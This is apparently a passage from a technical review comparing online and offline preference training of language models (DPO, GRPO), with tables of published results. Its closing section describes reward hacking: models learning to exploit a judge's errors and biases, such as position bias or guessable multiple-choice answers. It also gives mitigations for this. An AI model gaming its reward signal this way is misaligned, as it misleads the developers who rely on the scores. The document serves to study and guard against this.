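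Tang and colleagues attribute this to the changing data. As soon as an online model learns to separate the responses in one batch, it starts generating different ones, so it never has to become good at ranking a fixed set. The online models also did not rank their own samples significantly better than chance. Training made the dataset's preferred responses less likely under all the models, and the drop was largest for the offline models.

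### Why the online models wrote better

One possible reason is that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting model and the same data lead to the same updates. Training on them in random order worked little better than training on the ordinary offline data, except on the chatbot comparisons. Light shuffling did no harm. So the order in which the model sees the pairs matters, as well as which pairs it sees.

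Replacing IPO with plain SFT on the better response in each pair changed the result. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on most of the datasets, so the gap does not depend on a loss that compares two responses. But with SFT, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. This is probably because timing matters most when training lowers a response's probability. Lowering it corrects a fault if the model still writes that response, but mostly moves probability among other responses if the model has stopped writing it.

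Offline models barely improved on the SFT model when both responses in every pair came from a fully trained online model, so better responses did not close the gap. The most helpful data was close to what the SFT model itself would write. Pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from an early online checkpoint worked better than pairs from an early and a late online checkpoint. These SFT pairs were not clearly better than the original dataset, but that dataset was already close to the SFT model's own writing because the model had trained on both responses in every original pair.

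Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 3 and 11 billion parameters. Online training kept its advantage on most tasks, and the gap shrank only slowly as model size increased. These models are small and old by current standards, and a model judged all the outputs.

### When fresh samples are worth the cost

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the benefit of sampling more often from the latest model depends on how likely the best responses are at the start. They built tasks in which only the length of a response mattered. In one, shorter was always better, and the reference model rarely wrote the best responses. Sampling more often clearly helped. In another, the best length was the dataset's average, which the reference model already produced often, and sampling more often made little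 difference.

Pushing down rejected responses also helped when the best responses were unlikely. In that case, offline DPO beat SFT on the preferred responses, and combining DPO with fresh samples worked better than either offline DPO or PPO. When the best responses were likely, offline DPO did about as well as SFT. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that sampling provides a range of responses and the downward push quickly moves probability between them.

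They also found that preferred responses became less likely in some DPO runs and more likely in others. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on AlpacaFarm, both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely. In Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely. They believe this is because UltraFeedback pairs responses from different models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and these responses are easier to tell apart.

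Training on a model's own responses does not by itself prevent likelihood displacement, because two samples from the same model tend to be more alike than responses from different sources. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the model had written both responses in every pair, and refusals still dropped sharply. But those samples all came from the starting model. If the model had been sampled again during training, the harmful answers that had gained probability would have appeared among the new samples, and the judge could have rejected them. CHES filtering can avoid the problem without sampling again.

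The downward push may also have a different role in on-policy training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* measured whether each part of the loss had moved earlier checkpoints towards or away from responses generated by the final model. Under PPO and GRPO, the upward push moved the model towards those responses, and the downward push partly offset this. The paper suggests the offset keeps the model trying alternatives for longer.

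### How good the preferred responses need to be

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred response matters a great deal, although the results from Tang and colleagues might suggest that response quality matters little. Pan and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, used a reward model to sort other models' responses to the same prompts into five quality levels, and ran DPO on different combinations. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback prompts. The starting model scored 12.7%.

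| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the preferred response moved the win rate by up to 10.7 points, compared with at most 2.9 points for changing the rejected response. In a separate test that kept the preferred responses the same, a larger quality gap between the two responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

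So good responses from other models can improve a model a lot without any sampling during training. Pan and colleagues raised the win rate further, from 34.5% to 39.4%, by using the model's own samples for 10% of the rejected responses. When the preferred responses were poor, the same change raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

Their theory helps to reconcile this with the experiments by Tang and colleagues. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of preferred and rejected responses in the dataset. If the two responses in a pair are independent of each other, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

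$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A quality that is equally common in preferred and rejected responses cancels out in the ratio, as a shared opening does. If both responses come from the same excellent model, most of what makes them excellent cancels. This may be why such pairs helped so little in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Their pairs from an early and a late checkpoint also gave poor results, but cancellation does not explain this because those responses differed in quality. The responses' distance from the SFT model probably mattered there.

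Some developers combine the two kinds of data by keeping a good preferred response from another source and sampling only the rejected one from the current model. Pan and colleagues show that this is nearly the same as SFT. Averaged over the model's own samples, the gradient of the log-probability is zero:

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

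When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight of about $\beta/2$ in the DPO gradient. The downward pushes on rejected responses then cancel out on average, leaving the upward push on the preferred responses and a weak pull towards the reference model. In the experiments, this version of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same preferred responses. The downward pushes do not cancel out when a judge picks the worst of several samples as the rejected response, because that response is worse than a typical one.

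### When the model's own responses are too poor

On-policy training can fail if the model rarely writes anything good. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train three models on either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own, with the same preference model labelling both, and then trained the models for a second round. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

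| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama, which had already been trained extensively, gained most from its own responses from the start. Zephyr gained more from other models' responses at first, but its own later became much more useful. Phi-2 got worse with its own responses in both comparisons. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses that show it what people prefer, and later benefits more from its own high-quality responses.

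In the extreme case, the model never samples a correct response. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a prompt correctly, the chance of at least one correct answer in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.001$ and 12 samples, this is 1.2%. When all the sampled answers are wrong, DPO has no correct answer to prefer, so *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) skips such prompts. GRPO compares each sample's reward with the average for the same prompt, so these prompts give it no training signal either.

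How serious this is depends on what the model has to learn. A general habit, such as checking a calculation, may be rare in responses to any one prompt but still appear thousands of times in a large training run, and what the model learns on one prompt can carry over to others. Facts do not carry over in this way, so a model that learns to name Canberra as the capital of Australia does not thereby learn the capital of Kazakhstan.

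A controlled comparison in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is consistent with this limit. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, using the same code for every method. On the model with 0.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO reached 32.5% accuracy, slightly below the 34.0% of both SFT and DPO. On the model with 1.5 billion, it reached 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. Li attributes the change to the larger model solving enough problems to learn from its own solutions.

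Before training, the smaller model solved 19.6% of the problems and the larger one 31.2%. If all problems were equally hard, all four samples for a problem would be wrong 42% of the time for the smaller model and 22% for the larger one. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods ended within about half a point of each other on the harder problems in MATH. Li did not run reinforcement learning on the larger models.

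Before training, developers can check for this problem by drawing as many samples per prompt as they plan to use in training and counting how many prompts yield both a good and a bad response. The model needs a success rate of about 8% to have an even chance of at least one good response in eight samples. If its success rate is well below that on most prompts, SFT on demonstrations from people or a stronger model should come first. A small set of demonstrations may be enough if the supplied-opening test shows that the model fails only to produce the first few words.

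Sometimes a round of offline DPO is also needed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents two open models, used online DPO alone to train the 8-billion-parameter model. The same approach made the 70-billion-parameter model write short, brittle responses. Running offline DPO on responses from 24 other models before continuing online fixed this.

### How often to sample

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varying the number of updates between rounds of sampling. Their offline run used responses sampled from the model before training, so the data was on-policy at the start and became outdated as the model changed. The training signal came from a program that checked the final answer in the maths runs, and from a reward model in the instruction runs. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

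| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| New samples every 100 updates | 58.9% | – | – |
| New samples every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

Sampling new responses even occasionally during training gave most of the benefit. On maths, sampling every 100 updates worked as well as sampling at every step, and the differences between the last four rows are within the noise. Less frequent sampling is also easier to run, since many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

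*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) found a similar advantage for online DPO over offline DPO when both had the same number of labels. The models predict protein structures, and the score measures how closely a prediction matches the target, with 1 as a perfect match. With 100 labels, the two methods were about equal. With 1,000, online DPO reached 0.71 on average, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 whatever the number of labels. The result is for a single protein, so it is only loosely relevant to text.

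Sampling can take a lot of compute. In Li's experiments, GRPO used 46 times as much compute as offline training for the smallest model, and took about six times as long as SFT at 1.5 billion parameters. For the smaller *Apertus 1.5* model, the developers sampled 2.9 million responses, 12 for each of about 243,000 prompts. They used 24 nodes (servers with several processors each), eight of which only ran the judge. The 70-billion-parameter model needed 144 nodes, even with eight responses per prompt. Both runs finished within 12 hours.

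| Method | Sampling during training | Judge | Main remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | none | only to build the dataset, so people can do it | responses outside the pairs can gain probability unnoticed |
| Iterative DPO | between rounds | once per round | new faults go uncorrected until the next round |
| Online DPO or reinforcement learning | throughout | throughout, so usually automatic | the model can exploit the judge's errors |

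No amount of sampling helps with a correct response the model never writes, and every method that relies on a judge inherits its mistakes.

One compromise that saves compute is to sample a single round of responses from the SFT model and then run offline DPO on them. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for an agent that carries out research tasks. It has the SFT model attempt each task several times and pairs the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs. The data starts out close to what the model generates, the property that helped most in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, but nothing corrects the faults that appear during DPO.

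### When the model exploits the judge

A judge that makes mistakes does more damage in online training, because the model learns to write more of the responses that the judge overrates. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the judge was a small preference model, which became less accurate as the online model's responses moved away from the preference model's training data. The win rate rose at first and later fell, although the online models were still learning to produce responses that the preference model favoured. The preference model also had a slight bias towards one position in a pair, which online training exploited, so Tang and colleagues had it compare each pair in both orders.

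Biases in the reward model can cancel the advantage of training on the model's own samples. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper attributes this to the reward model's biases, which online training amplifies. In offline DPO, the reward model labels a fixed set of responses once, so the model being trained is never rewarded for new responses that exploit those biases.

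Programs that check answers are harder to fool, but they can still reward the wrong thing. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their maths data because a model can guess the right option without any useful reasoning. For open-ended tasks, it helps to have a second judge, not used in training, compare samples from each round. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's fall, the developer should stop and read the samples.
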